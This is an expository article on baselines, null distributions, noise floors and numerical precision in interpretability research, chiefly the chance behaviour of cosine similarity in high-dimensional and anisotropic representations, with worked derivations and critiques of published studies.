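# Baselines, noise floors and numerical precision in interpretability measurements of neural networks

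## What is being measured, and why a number needs a reference point

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside trained neural networks. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares one strand of it, mechanistic interpretability, to reverse engineering a compiled program into source code. Much of interpretability research is measurement. Researchers extract vectors and matrices from a network and compute how closely two vectors align, or how strongly a matrix stretches one direction compared with the rest.

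Interpretability measurements often produce small numbers. Two vectors may have a similarity of 0.05 on a scale that runs to 1, or one value in a long list may be slightly higher than its neighbours. To tell whether such a number means anything, a researcher has to compare it with the number the same calculation gives when there is nothing to find. Sometimes the researcher can derive this baseline on paper. Otherwise, they have to simulate it or repeat the measurement on something known to lack the effect.

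### Activations, weights and the residual stream

The weights of a network are the numbers it learns during training. They are stored in matrices and stay the same for every input. Activations are the numbers the network computes from an input, so they change from one input to the next.

Most language models today are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP part, which processes each token separately. A layer does not replace the vector that it receives. It computes a contribution and adds it. In the notation of Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, layer $i$ receives $x_i$, computes $c_i$, and passes on

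$$x_{i+1} = x_i + c_i.$$

This running total is the residual stream, the vector that each layer reads from and adds to. Elhage and colleagues say it has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, it has 4,096.

Elhage and colleagues also point out that the residual stream has no privileged basis. If you rotate the whole stream, and rotate every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, the model behaves exactly as before. So there is no particular reason to expect an individual coordinate to represent anything, and researchers mostly look at directions instead.

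### How researchers obtain a direction

A direction is a vector whose length does not matter, so researchers usually scale it to length 1. They hope that movement along it corresponds to something a person can name.

The simplest way to find a direction is to take a difference of means. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) averages the activations from prompts that call for reasoning, does the same for prompts that call for factual recall, and subtracts the recall average from the reasoning average. If the reasoning examples average (3, 1) and the recall examples average (1, 1), the direction is (2, 0). In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) apply the same method to two sets of written-out reasoning, one that mentions a hint planted in the question and one that does not. They then steer the model, which means adding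 the direction to its residual stream as it writes, to see whether it mentions the hint more often.

A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that learns to distinguish two classes using only the activations. Its weights form a vector with one entry per activation dimension, so they also define a direction. *Beyond Fixed Directions* uses both methods.

With a sparse autoencoder (SAE) nobody chooses the concept in advance. An SAE is a network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Patrawala and colleagues write this as

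$$c = e + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \beta_i v_i,$$

where the $v_i$ are dictionary directions, the $\beta_i$ say how much of each is present, $e$ is whatever the sum fails to capture, and $k$ is usually below 500. A researcher looks at what switches a direction on and gives it a label afterwards.

### Cosine similarity and singular values

Researchers usually compare two directions using cosine similarity, which is the inner product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the inner product is 3·4 + 4·3 = 24 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96, an angle of about 16 degrees. For (3, 4) and (4, −3), the inner product is 0, so the vectors are perpendicular. For (3, 4) and (−3, −4), the cosine is −1. Doubling either vector doesn't change the cosine.

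Researchers use cosine similarity to check whether two methods have found the same thing. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025), for example, reports cosines between SAE directions and probe directions taken from the same place in the model. Nguyen and colleagues built difference-of-means directions both from a model's own reasoning and from template sentences. The cosine between the two versions was 0.80 in Gemma-3 12B, 0.26 in Gemma-3 4B and −0.01 in Qwen-3.5 9B. Directions they found by optimisation had cosines within 0.04 of zero with both versions, but steered the 12B model about equally well. So a cosine near zero does not show that two directions have different effects on the model.

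For a matrix the corresponding tool is the singular value decomposition. Every matrix has a set of perpendicular input directions that it sends to perpendicular outputs, and the singular values are the non-negative factors by which it stretches them. Consider

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

It sends (1, 1) to (3, 3), three times as long, and (1, −1) to (−1, 1), which has the same length but points the other way. The singular values are 3 and 1. (The flip shows up in the output direction, never as a minus sign on the singular value.)

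A 2×2 matrix whose entries all equal 1 sends every vector onto a single line, and its singular values are 2 and 0. If an error of one per cent changes the bottom-right entry to 1.01, the singular values become about 2.005 and 0.005. The matrix now technically has a second direction, but only because of that error. Researchers face the same problem when they try to work out how many singular values of a weight update reflect something the model learned. A weight update is the change in a weight matrix during further training. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, argues that nobody can tell without comparing the update with a random matrix of the same shape.

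### A cosine of 0.05

Suppose a researcher has directions for two concepts in a 4,096-dimensional residual stream and wants to know whether the model represents the concepts as related. The directions have a cosine similarity of 0.05, which corresponds to an angle of about 87 degrees. Most people would call that perpendicular.

Nguyen and colleagues calibrate their comparisons against random directions. In their models, which have between 2,560 and 4,096 dimensions, the cosines between random directions are centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.016 to 0.020, so they note that anything beyond 0.05 "already exceeds 3 SD". This is true at 4,096 dimensions, where 0.05 is 3.2 standard deviations, but at 2,560 it is only 2.5. In the 384-dimensional space of *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026), the standard deviation is 0.051, so a cosine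 of 0.05 is ordinary for two unrelated directions.

The spread of cosines expected by chance depends on more than the number of dimensions. Patrawala and colleagues measured cosines between the contributions of neighbouring layers in Llama 3.1 8B, but took the two contributions from different tokens so that one layer could not be responding to the other. The mean was −0.004 and the standard deviation was 0.033, about twice what random directions in 4,096 dimensions would give. Their own cut-off, a cosine of −0.1, is therefore roughly three standard deviations from the mean, rather than the six it would be for random directions. A cosine of 0.05 is about 1.6 standard deviations from the mean, although directions for concepts may not behave like layer contributions, so this spread may not apply to them.

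### What to compare it with

Neuroscience has a well-known example of a missing comparison. Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what the people were feeling. They ran a standard analysis on each of the scan's 8,064 voxels (small volumes). Sixteen appeared to respond to the photographs, at a threshold that chance alone passes once in a thousand tests. But 8,064 tests at that threshold should produce about eight false positives whatever is scanned, and neighbouring voxels share noise, so false positives tend to cluster. When the team corrected for the number of tests, no voxel remained significant.

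We know in advance that a dead salmon does no social reasoning. If a method finds social reasoning there anyway, finding it in a living person with the same method shows very little. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to neural networks with random weights.

The salmon is a comparison object that lacks the structure being claimed. A baseline is the value a measure takes on a specified object of this kind, and it need not be zero. For example, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) scores the overlap between attention heads, the separate units that make up a layer's attention. For two random heads of size 128 in a 768-dimensional stream, the expected score is 128/(768 + 128 + 1), or about 0.143, and a simulation gives the same value. The score adds up squared overlaps, which cannot cancel, so chance alone lifts it above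 zero.

Even for the same pair of objects, the baseline depends on the measure. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) compares low-dimensional subspaces of a residual stream with about 4,000 dimensions. The angle between random subspaces is 88.7 degrees, which is nearly orthogonal. For centred kernel alignment, a similarity score from 0 to 1, the random baseline can be as high as 0.2, so a score of 0.15 may be no higher than chance.

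A researcher can't tell from one baseline value how much the measure varies by chance. That requires the null distribution, which is the spread of values the measure takes when the claimed relation is absent. The p-value is the share of that distribution at least as extreme as the observed value. People often misread it as the probability that the claim is false.

A calibration distribution is a null distribution computed or sampled for a particular measurement. Patrawala and colleagues made one with their mismatched tokens. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) makes one for similarity scores between networks by repeatedly shuffling how items are paired across the two networks and recomputing the score each time. If 20 of 1,000 shuffles give a score at least as high as the observed one, the p-value is about 0.02.

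The noise floor is how large a measured value gets from chance, finite data or rounding alone. In *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, Zhu (2026) estimates a rounding floor for each layer of a model and marks a layer as uninterpretable if its measured value falls below that floor.

The literature uses "baseline" more loosely than this. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) calls a whole null distribution its "statistical baseline". In feature attribution, which scores how much each part of an input contributed to an output, a baseline is a reference input, such as an all-black image, that the method compares with the real one. It need not be related to chance.

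### Three sources of a spurious value

The geometry of a space determines how large the cosine between two random directions is likely to be, and we can work this out without data or a computer. About 97 per cent of random pairs have a cosine larger than 0.05 in size in two dimensions, compared with about a third in 384 dimensions. Intuition from two-dimensional drawings is therefore a poor guide to which values are surprising. Collecting more examples does not change these proportions, because they depend only on the number of dimensions.

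Limited training data can also make a score misleading. Nguyen and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model would admit to the planted hint, and scored them by AUROC, the chance that a random positive example ranks above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing). Every probe scored 1.00 on its training data. On new questions from GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the probes for single hints scored 0.61 to 0.70. The team notes that even these scores are optimistic, because they chose the best layer using the same test questions. A typical GPQA training set had about 277 examples, while the probes' inputs had at least 2,560 dimensions. With more dimensions than examples, a linear classifier can generally fit any labelling, even a random one, so a perfect training score was close to guaranteed.

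Rounding error can also make up much of a measurement. Computers store numbers to a limited number of digits, and bf16, a common format for language models, keeps only two or three. Zhu studied models made by adding together the weight changes from two separate trainings, and wanted to measure the part of a layer's output that appears only when both changes are present. This takes four runs and a difference between four nearly equal vectors. The subtraction cancels the large part the vectors share but leaves rounding errors. In bf16 the result fell between 0.0101 and 0.0116 in all 1,296 conditions, so it looked like a constant. When Zhu recomputed it for 36 conditions in fp32, which keeps about seven digits, the values dropped to between 0.0012 and 0.0040. Zhu concluded that 75 to 90 per cent of the original measurement was rounding error.

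Rounding can also swamp quantities not usually thought of as small differences, such as gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes inside the network. *More Bits Won't Fix It* (2026) compares gradients in bf16 and fp32 versions of Gemma-4-12B and finds that in the lower layers, the bf16 gradient carries almost no information about the fp32 one.

A baseline for one of these sources does not protect against the others. Zhu's sweep covered two task pairs, six kinds of prompt and three random seeds, and the false constant appeared in all of them because every run used the same arithmetic. Recomputing in fp32 exposed it, but fp32 would not have fixed the probes that Nguyen and colleagues trained on too few examples.

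The random-direction null fails differently, because it doesn't account for data shared between the two directions being compared. Suppose A, B and C are equal-sized batches of activations from the same kind of text, so there is no real difference between them. One direction is the mean of A minus the mean of C, and the other is the mean of B minus the mean of C. Both include the same sampling error from C, so in a high-dimensional stream their cosine will typically be near 0.5. That is 32 standard deviations from the mean for random directions in 4,096 dimensions, and it comes entirely from reusing C as the control group.

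To interpret the cosine of 0.05, a reader needs to know how the researcher got the two directions, whether any of the same examples were used for both, how evenly the activations spread over the 4,096 dimensions, and what number format the model ran in. It also matters whether this was the only pair examined or the best of several thousand, because a single pair of truly random directions has a cosine at least that far from zero about once in 700 tries.

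## The cosine similarity of random directions

A cosine of 0.05 in 4,096 dimensions is 3.2 standard deviations above zero under a null distribution that takes a few lines to derive.

### The null distribution

We draw two vectors of length 1 in $d$ dimensions independently, each equally likely to point in any direction. Rotating the whole space doesn't change the angle between them, so we can rotate it until the second vector lies along the first coordinate axis. The first vector is still uniformly random, and its cosine with the second is now its first coordinate, $Z$.

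So how large is one coordinate of a random unit vector? It is as likely to be negative as positive, so its mean is 0. The squares of the $d$ coordinates add up to 1 and no coordinate is special, so each square averages $1/d$. That average square is the variance:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Z) = \frac{1}{d}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

At 4,096 dimensions the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 0.0156.

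The full distribution takes one more step. A unit vector whose first coordinate is $z$ has a length of $\sqrt{1-z^2}$ left for its other coordinates, so all such vectors form a smaller sphere of that radius. The area of the smaller sphere shrinks as $z$ moves away from zero, and shrinks faster the more dimensions there are. After a correction for the slope of the original sphere, the density is

$$f(z) = \frac{\Gamma(d/2)}{\sqrt{\pi}\,\Gamma((d-1)/2)}\,(1-z^2)^{(d-3)/2}.$$

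The fraction with the gamma functions only scales the density so that the total probability is 1. The distribution is a Beta distribution stretched to run from −1 to 1. In three dimensions the exponent is zero, so every cosine is equally likely, as *Phase Transition in Limiting Distributions of Coherence of High-Dimensional Random Matrices* (2011) points out. In 4,096 dimensions the exponent is 2,046.5, and the density at 0.05 is about 0.6 per cent of the density at zero.

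The probability of a cosine larger than $t$ in either direction is

$$\Pr(|Z| > t) = I_{1-t^2}\!\left(\tfrac{d-1}{2}, \tfrac{1}{2}\right),$$

where $I$ is the regularised incomplete beta function, which most statistical software includes. For $t = 0.05$ and $d = 4{,}096$ it gives 0.0014.

All of this assumes isotropic directions, but hidden states in transformers are often anisotropic. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, found average cosines well above zero in models of text, speech and images.

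### Why random directions are nearly perpendicular

The cosine similarity of two unit vectors is a sum of $d$ products, one per coordinate. When the vectors are random, each product is small and equally likely to be positive or negative, so most of the sum cancels. Geometrically, a random vector spreads its length over all $d$ dimensions, but only one dimension runs along a given vector and the other $d - 1$ are perpendicular to it.

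In three dimensions, about 3 per cent of random pairs are within 1.8 degrees of a right angle. In 4,096 dimensions, 95 per cent are. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, put a bound on how quickly this happens. The probability that the angle differs from 90 degrees by $\epsilon$ or more is at most

$$K\sqrt{d}\,(\cos \epsilon)^{d-2},$$

where $K$ is a constant that doesn't depend on $d$. Since $\cos\epsilon$ is below 1, raising it to a power in the thousands makes it tiny.

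The table gives limits calculated from the exact distribution. A 95% limit of 0.0306 means that 95% of random pairs have a cosine between −0.0306 and 0.0306.

| Dimensions | Standard deviation | 95% limit | 99.9% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1000 | 0.196 | 0.323 |
| 768 | 0.0361 | 0.0707 | 0.118 |
| 4,096 | 0.0156 | 0.0306 | 0.0514 |
| 16,384 | 0.0078 | 0.0153 | 0.0257 |

At 4,096 dimensions, a cosine of 0.05 is well above the 95% limit and just below the 99.9% limit. The same value is ordinary at 768 dimensions, but at 16,384 it is 6.4 standard deviations from zero.

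People usually take these limits from a normal distribution, at 1.96 and 3.29 standard deviations. Cai and colleagues show that the angle's distribution is already close to normal at five dimensions, and the approximation is accurate enough for most purposes. It is least accurate for cosines far from zero when there are few dimensions. At 100 dimensions, the exact probability of a cosine beyond 0.5 is about one in ten million, and the normal approximation gives a value nearly six times as high.

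### The best match among many

The p-value of 0.0014 applies to a single pair chosen before anyone looked at its cosine. But researchers often compare a probe direction with every direction in an SAE's dictionary and report the closest. If the dictionary has 65,536 directions and the probe direction is random, about 90 dictionary directions (65,536 × 0.0014) will have an absolute cosine of at least 0.05 with the probe.

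To see how large the best match should be, note that a single chance cosine exceeds $t$ with a probability of very roughly $e^{-dt^2/2}$. Among $N$ cosines, the expected number above $t$ is $N$ times that, which falls to 1 when

$$t = \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln N}{d}}.$$

With $N = 65{,}536$ and $d = 4{,}096$, this is 0.074. A best match of 0.05 in the dictionary is therefore lower than chance would typically produce.

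The formula slightly overestimates the largest cosine, because the true probability of exceeding $t$ is smaller than $e^{-dt^2/2}$. The median largest positive cosine in such a search is 0.066, or 0.069 if large negative cosines also count as matches. A best match of either sign is significant at the 5 per cent level if its absolute value exceeds about 0.077. The formula's error grows in smaller spaces. At 100 dimensions it gives 0.47, while the true median for the largest positive cosine is 0.41, and at 22 dimensions or fewer it gives an impossible cosine above 1.

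The formula's value grows slowly with dictionary size, because the size enters only through a logarithm. Making the dictionary 16 times larger, to about a million directions, raises the value only from 0.074 to 0.082.

Real dictionary directions are not independent. The expected count of 90 still holds, because it only requires the probe direction to be random. The dependence does affect the best match, because a dictionary full of near-duplicates has fewer separate chances of a high similarity. A permutation test that repeats the whole search on each shuffle accounts for this dependence.

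Comparing the dictionary directions with each other is a much larger search, of about 2.1 billion pairs. Cai and colleagues work out the smallest angle among $n$ random directions. Its squared cosine, multiplied by $d$, is

$$4 \ln n - \ln \ln n$$

plus a random term whose distribution they give. For 65,536 directions in 4,096 dimensions, the first term alone puts the largest cosine at 0.104. The second term lowers this to 0.101, and the median of the full distribution is about 0.096. So if the closest two directions in a dictionary have a cosine of 0.09, that is no reason to think they are related.

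Statisticians call this effect spurious correlation. A correlation coefficient is the cosine between two lists of numbers after subtracting each list's mean, so anyone who searches enough variables will find a strong correlation by chance.

### When a cosine near zero is the claim

Picking the largest cosines from many pairs of directions can make chance similarity look like a real relation. The opposite mistake is to treat a cosine near zero as a discovery, for example as a sign that the model represents two concepts separately. Random directions in a high-dimensional space usually have a cosine near zero anyway. At 4,096 dimensions, about 5 per cent of random pairs have a cosine within 0.001 of zero.

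There has been a public dispute about this. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, argue that language models represent hierarchies of concepts through right angles. They work with unembedding vectors, which a model uses at its last step to score each possible next token. They first whiten these vectors, which means subtracting the mean and rescaling so that the variance is the same in every direction, and then estimate one vector for each category of words.

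They reason that making a model's output more about animals should not change whether it prefers mammals to birds. From this they prove that, if exact category vectors exist, the vector for "animal" is perpendicular to the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal". They tested this on Gemma-2B, an open model from Google, with 593 noun categories from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. The cosines were close to zero, as predicted.

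Critics replied that almost any input would have passed these tests. *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ran the published code on emotion words and on five "nonsense" categories of unrelated objects such as toasters, penguins and submarines. Both gave similar right angles, and the nonsense categories also formed the geometric shapes (polytopes) that Park and colleagues had reported for real ones. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues extended the critique in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, finding the same geometry with random, untrained unembedding vectors. Gemma-2B has 2,048 dimensions, so the cosines between random directions have a standard deviation of only 0.022. The critics add that whitening also pushes vectors towards being perpendicular.

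*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* includes a small example with made-up concepts. Six tokens, a to f, have perpendicular vectors of length 1. Call a, b and c "bleggs", and call a on its own a "lant". If a category's vector is the average of its tokens' vectors, then

$$\text{blegg} \cdot \text{lant} = \tfrac{1}{3}, \qquad \text{blegg} \cdot \text{blegg} = \tfrac{1}{3},$$

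so "blegg" is exactly perpendicular to "lant minus blegg", although neither word means anything. (The post uses the sum of the three vectors where it needs the average. With the sum, the inner product is −2, and this particular right angle disappears.)

In the comments on the first post, a member of Park's team agreed that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines and pointed to a new version of the paper that included them.

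The first new control replaces each category's parent with a randomly chosen category. The cosines move far from zero, and Park and colleagues take this to show that high dimension alone does not explain the result. They are right, because the parent appears on both sides of the comparison, once by itself and once subtracted from the child. If parent and child are unrelated vectors of equal length, and the dimension is high enough to make them nearly perpendicular, the cosine between the parent and "child minus parent" is about −0.71. The null distribution for two independent directions is therefore the wrong one for this measurement.

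For the second control, they shuffled the unembedding vectors among the tokens. This destroys the meaning of the categories but keeps the word lists nested, so every word under "mammal" is still under "animal". The right angles remained, so nested lists are enough to produce them, as in the blegg example.

In the third control, Park and colleagues broke the nesting by estimating each category's vector from its own random 70 per cent of the words. The cosines stayed near zero with the real vectors but moved to around −0.2 with the shuffled ones. A cosine of −0.2 is about what this procedure should give when the words in a category have nothing in common, although Park and colleagues call it "highly nontrivial" in a high-dimensional space and it would be nine standard deviations from zero for two independent directions. If tokens are perpendicular and categories are plain averages, the expected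 value is −0.24 for a child category half the size of its parent and −0.16 for one a quarter of the size.

The real vectors did not change, which is the useful finding. The direction for "animal" hardly depends on which animals are used to compute it, so the words must share something. Another of the paper's tests supports this more directly. Park and colleagues measured held-out words along their category's vector, on a scale where 1 means full membership. The words scored near 1 with the real vectors and near 0 after shuffling.

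The evidence that Gemma-2B represents these categories linearly is good. The evidence from right angles is weaker, and its strength varies from one right angle to another. Their theorem also implies that "animal" is perpendicular to the difference between "bird" and "mammal", but the parent vector appears in only one of the two vectors being compared, and three unrelated random vectors would also give a cosine near zero. The polytopes are weak evidence for a similar reason, since any handful of random points in a high-dimensional space are the corners of a polytope. One commenter drew tokens at random from Gemma's vocabulary and also found polytopes, though the random sets lay closer to the centre than the animals did.

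The critics also thought it a bad sign that "joy" and "sadness" were perpendicular, because they expected the two to point in opposite directions. Park's team answered that some contexts make both words more likely, so there is no reason to expect a negative cosine. The critics accepted that the new shuffling controls were much better, but still worried that if joy and sadness are perpendicular, steering by subtracting one doesn't give you the other.

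### A significant cosine can still be small

The squared cosine is the share of one vector's squared length that lies along the other. For a cosine of 0.05, this share is 0.25 per cent. The average for random directions in 4,096 dimensions is 1/4,096, or about 0.024 per cent. The observed share is therefore about ten times the random average, but 99.75 per cent of the squared length is still orthogonal to the other vector. The share reaches half only when the cosine is about 0.71.

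As models get wider, the p-value of a given cosine falls but the share stays the same. At 16,384 dimensions, a cosine of 0.05 has a p-value below one in a billion and a share of only 0.25 per cent. In a wide enough model, almost any real relation between two directions will be statistically significant, even one too slight to be of interest.

However, a direction with a small share may still be important to the model. A researcher has to change a component to test whether it matters to behaviour.

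### Testing a three-standard-deviation rule

Many papers use a single cut-off of three standard deviations. A recent example is *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, which studies search models that rank machine-written passages above human-written ones. The paper subtracts each human passage's vector from that of its machine rewrite and tests whether these differences all point in roughly the same direction. The vectors have 768 dimensions, so three standard deviations is 0.108, and the paper treats cosines beyond that as unusually strong alignment.

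The rule is sound for one pair of random directions. The normal curve puts 0.27 per cent of cosines beyond the cut-off, and the exact distribution puts 0.26 per cent. But the paper usually applies the rule to more than one pair, which is a problem.

Within each dataset, the team averages the cosine over many pairs of differences, and averages vary much less than single values. With 100 random differences there are 4,950 pairs, and the standard deviation of the average cosine drops from 0.036 to 0.0005. Three standard deviations is 0.0015, about 70 times lower than the line the team drew. The team reports that a few datasets fall near or below the line and treats them as exceptions. By this calculation, an average of 0.05 would be far beyond chance for random directions, so some of those datasets may not be exceptions.

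The team also compares the average difference in one dataset with the average difference in another. The rule is correct here too, provided the underlying differences are isotropic, because the average of many such random vectors also points in a uniformly random direction. The team acknowledges that the vectors are probably not isotropic and adds a second test, which randomly flips the sign of each difference and recomputes the statistics 1,000 times. This removes any consistent direction from human to machine text but otherwise keeps the uneven geometry of the real vectors. All three alignment statistics of the original data were higher than in any of the 1,000 repetitions, which supports the claim much better than the line at 0.108 does.

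The sign flips also account for a bias that the three-standard-deviation line would miss. One of the three statistics is the average cosine between each difference and the mean of all the differences in its dataset. Each difference contributes to that mean, so even random vectors give a positive average cosine of roughly $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ passages, or 0.108 for about 85 passages. The flipped versions have the same bias, so comparing against them keeps it from being mistaken for alignment.

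The rule is instead too lenient when used to search a dictionary for the best match. About 177 of 65,536 random dictionary directions would pass it. Keeping the false-positive rate at 5 per cent for the best match of either sign requires a cut-off closer to 4.9 standard deviations.

Alignment can be modest even when it is clearly real. In FEVER, a dataset of claims for fact-checking, the differences have an average cosine of 0.15 with the dataset's overall direction. A difference with that cosine has about 2 per cent of its squared length along the shared direction. One passage in FEVER has a cosine of −0.22, so its rewrite moved the opposite way.

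## Baselines for representations that are not spread evenly

The formula $1/\sqrt{d}$ for the standard deviation of a chance cosine holds when at least one of the two vectors is equally likely to point in any direction. Activations rarely meet this condition, and neither do the directions researchers compute from them. Activations often have a mean far from zero, which raises all the cosines between them. They also vary much more in some directions than in others, which spreads the cosines more widely around their average. Either property can make an ordinary cosine look surprising when compared with the isotropic null.

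### A non-zero mean

The activations (11, 1) and (11, −1) have a cosine similarity of 120/122, or about 0.98. If the average activation in this layer is (10, 0), subtracting it leaves (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular, so nearly all of the similarity came from the mean.

To see how large this effect is in general, write each activation as the mean $\mu$ plus a deviation. For two unrelated activations, the deviations average out of the inner product and leave $\|\mu\|^2$. The squared length of one activation averages $\|\mu\|^2 + V$, where $V$ is the total variance over all dimensions. The average cosine of unrelated activations is therefore about

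$$b = \frac{\|\mu\|^2}{\|\mu\|^2 + V}.$$

If the squared length of the mean equals the total variance, $b$ is 0.5 whether the representations have 100 dimensions or 16,384, so a wider model does not by itself lower $b$.

Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy (2026), in *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models*, measured this in three models trained on program code, using 10,000 random pairs of programs per layer. The average cosine ranged from 0.74 to 0.98. They also divided the length of the mean activation by the average length of an activation. The square of that ratio should roughly equal the average cosine, by the formula above. For CodeLlama, the ratio ranges from 0.85 to 0.99 across layers, which predicts average cosines from 0.72 to 0.98. The measured range is 0.74 to 0.97.

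Earlier work had concluded from similarity measures that C-like languages, or Go, are central to how language models represent code. When Diera and colleagues subtracted the mean and compared only programs of similar length, they found no single central language. The length restriction was also needed because, in one layer of Qwen2.5-Coder, the similarity between a programming language and English correlated strongly with the average length of that language's programs (a rank correlation of 0.96 in absolute value).

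The baseline also depends on which vector the researcher extracts. *Lost in State Space* (2026) examines Mamba, a language model that has no attention and carries a running state from token to token. The final states for ten sentences on unrelated topics had an average cosine of 0.9999, with a standard deviation of 0.000044. When the vectors were averages over all tokens instead, the average cosine was 0.453, with a standard deviation of 0.328. A cosine of 0.9997 between two final states would therefore be unusually low.

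A shared mean does not explain every high average cosine similarity. Godey and colleagues found that layers with a longer mean vector also had higher average cosines in many transformers, but not in the speech models HuBERT and Whisper-base.

Comparisons can still be useful when all the cosines are high, because adding the same amount to every cosine leaves their order unchanged. Rosina Fernandez, Guillaume and Wisniewski (2025), in *Assessing the Impact of Anisotropy in Neural Representations of Speech*, used cosines from a speech model to search 1,000 recordings for a spoken word that occurred in ten of them. In the best layer, 55 per cent of the top ten results contained the word, compared with 17 per cent for a standard set of acoustic features. The search worked even in the last layers, where the cosines hardly varied.

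### Subtracting a baseline from the score

Ethayarajh (2019) introduced the usual correction for a high average cosine between vectors in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*. The paper measures how much a model's vector for a word changes from one sentence to another. The raw measure, self-similarity, is the average cosine between vectors of the same word in different sentences. For each layer, Ethayarajh also computed the average cosine between 1,000 randomly sampled word occurrences and subtracted this baseline from the raw measure.

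How to interpret a self-similarity of 0.95 depends on the baseline, which is the average cosine between random words. If the baseline is 0, the model barely changes the word's vector between contexts, but if it is 0.99, two uses of the same word are less alike than two random words. In GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, the baseline was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer.

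The subtraction has a side effect. Suppose all activations have similar lengths and vary mostly at right angles to the mean. A pair whose cosine is $c$ after subtracting the mean from both vectors then has a raw cosine of

$$b + (1 - b)\,c,$$

and the adjusted score is $(1-b)\,c$. For $c = 0.5$, this is 0.2 when the baseline is 0.6 and only 0.005 when the baseline is 0.99. Adjusted scores from layers with different baselines are therefore not comparable. Ethayarajh found that adjusted self-similarity in GPT-2's last layer was close to zero and concluded that the vectors there were almost maximally specific to their contexts. But with a baseline close to 1, the adjusted score can't be far above zero whatever the model does. Dividing it by $1-b$ would remove this compression.

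### Coordinates that dominate the cosine

A cosine is a sum with one term per coordinate, so a researcher can calculate how much each coordinate contributes to the average cosine. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) did this for 500,000 random pairs of tokens in four models from 2018 and 2019, each with 768 dimensions. In the last layer of GPT-2, the average cosine was 0.885, and three coordinates accounted for 97 per cent of it. In two layers of XLNet, one coordinate accounted for over 99 per cent. In XLNet's final layer, the largest coordinate averaged 180, while the others averaged about −0.08.

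If a dominant coordinate is nearly constant, it raises every cosine by about the same amount and the differences between pairs still reflect the rest of the vector, but if it varies a lot, it also determines which pairs look similar. To distinguish these cases, Timkey and van Schijndel deleted the dominant coordinates and checked how well the new cosines predicted the old ones. In layer 11 of GPT-2, the new cosines explained 97 per cent of the variation in the old ones after the top coordinate was deleted, but only 35 per cent after the top three were. In layer 11 of BERT, deleting one of the 768 coordinates reduced this to 5 per cent, so the original cosines depended almost entirely on that coordinate.

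Timkey and van Schijndel then set individual coordinates to zero and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The coordinates that dominated the cosine did not have a similarly large effect on the predictions. A high cosine in these layers is therefore weak evidence that the model treats two tokens alike.

### Unequal variances

If the mean activation is zero, the cosines of unrelated activations are centred on zero, as the isotropic null assumes, but their standard deviation can still be much larger than $1/\sqrt{d}$.

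To derive the spread, choose perpendicular axes along which the data are uncorrelated (the principal components) and call the variances along them $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_d$. The inner product of two independent activations is a sum of $d$ products. Each product has mean zero and variance $\lambda_i^2$, so the variance of the sum is $\sum \lambda_i^2$. The squared length of each activation averages $\sum \lambda_i$. Dividing gives

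$$\mathrm{Var}(\cos) \approx \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2} = \frac{1}{d_{\text{eff}}}.$$

The effective dimension $d_{\text{eff}}$ is $d$ when all the variances are equal, which gives back the isotropic formula, and 1 when one direction has all the variance.

Suppose one direction in a 4,096-dimensional stream has 10 per cent of the variance and the other 4,095 share the rest equally. The squared shares add up to

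$$0.1^2 + \frac{0.9^2}{4{,}095} = 0.0102,$$

so the effective dimension is about 98 and the standard deviation rises from 0.016 to 0.10. A cosine of 0.05, which was 3.2 standard deviations from zero, is now half of one. The table repeats the calculation for other shares.

| Share of variance in one direction | Effective dimension | Standard deviation | 0.05 in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
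| Equal to the others | 4,096 | 0.016 | 3.2 |
| 1% | 2,947 | 0.018 | 2.7 |
| 5% | 368 | 0.052 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 98 | 0.101 | 0.5 |
| 30% | 11 | 0.300 | 0.2 |

The formula assumes that all activations have the same length, which is only roughly true. It becomes exact if the researcher scales all vectors to length 1 before calculating the shares and the scaled vectors average to zero. For normally distributed activations with 10 per cent of the raw variance in one direction, the exact standard deviation is 0.087.

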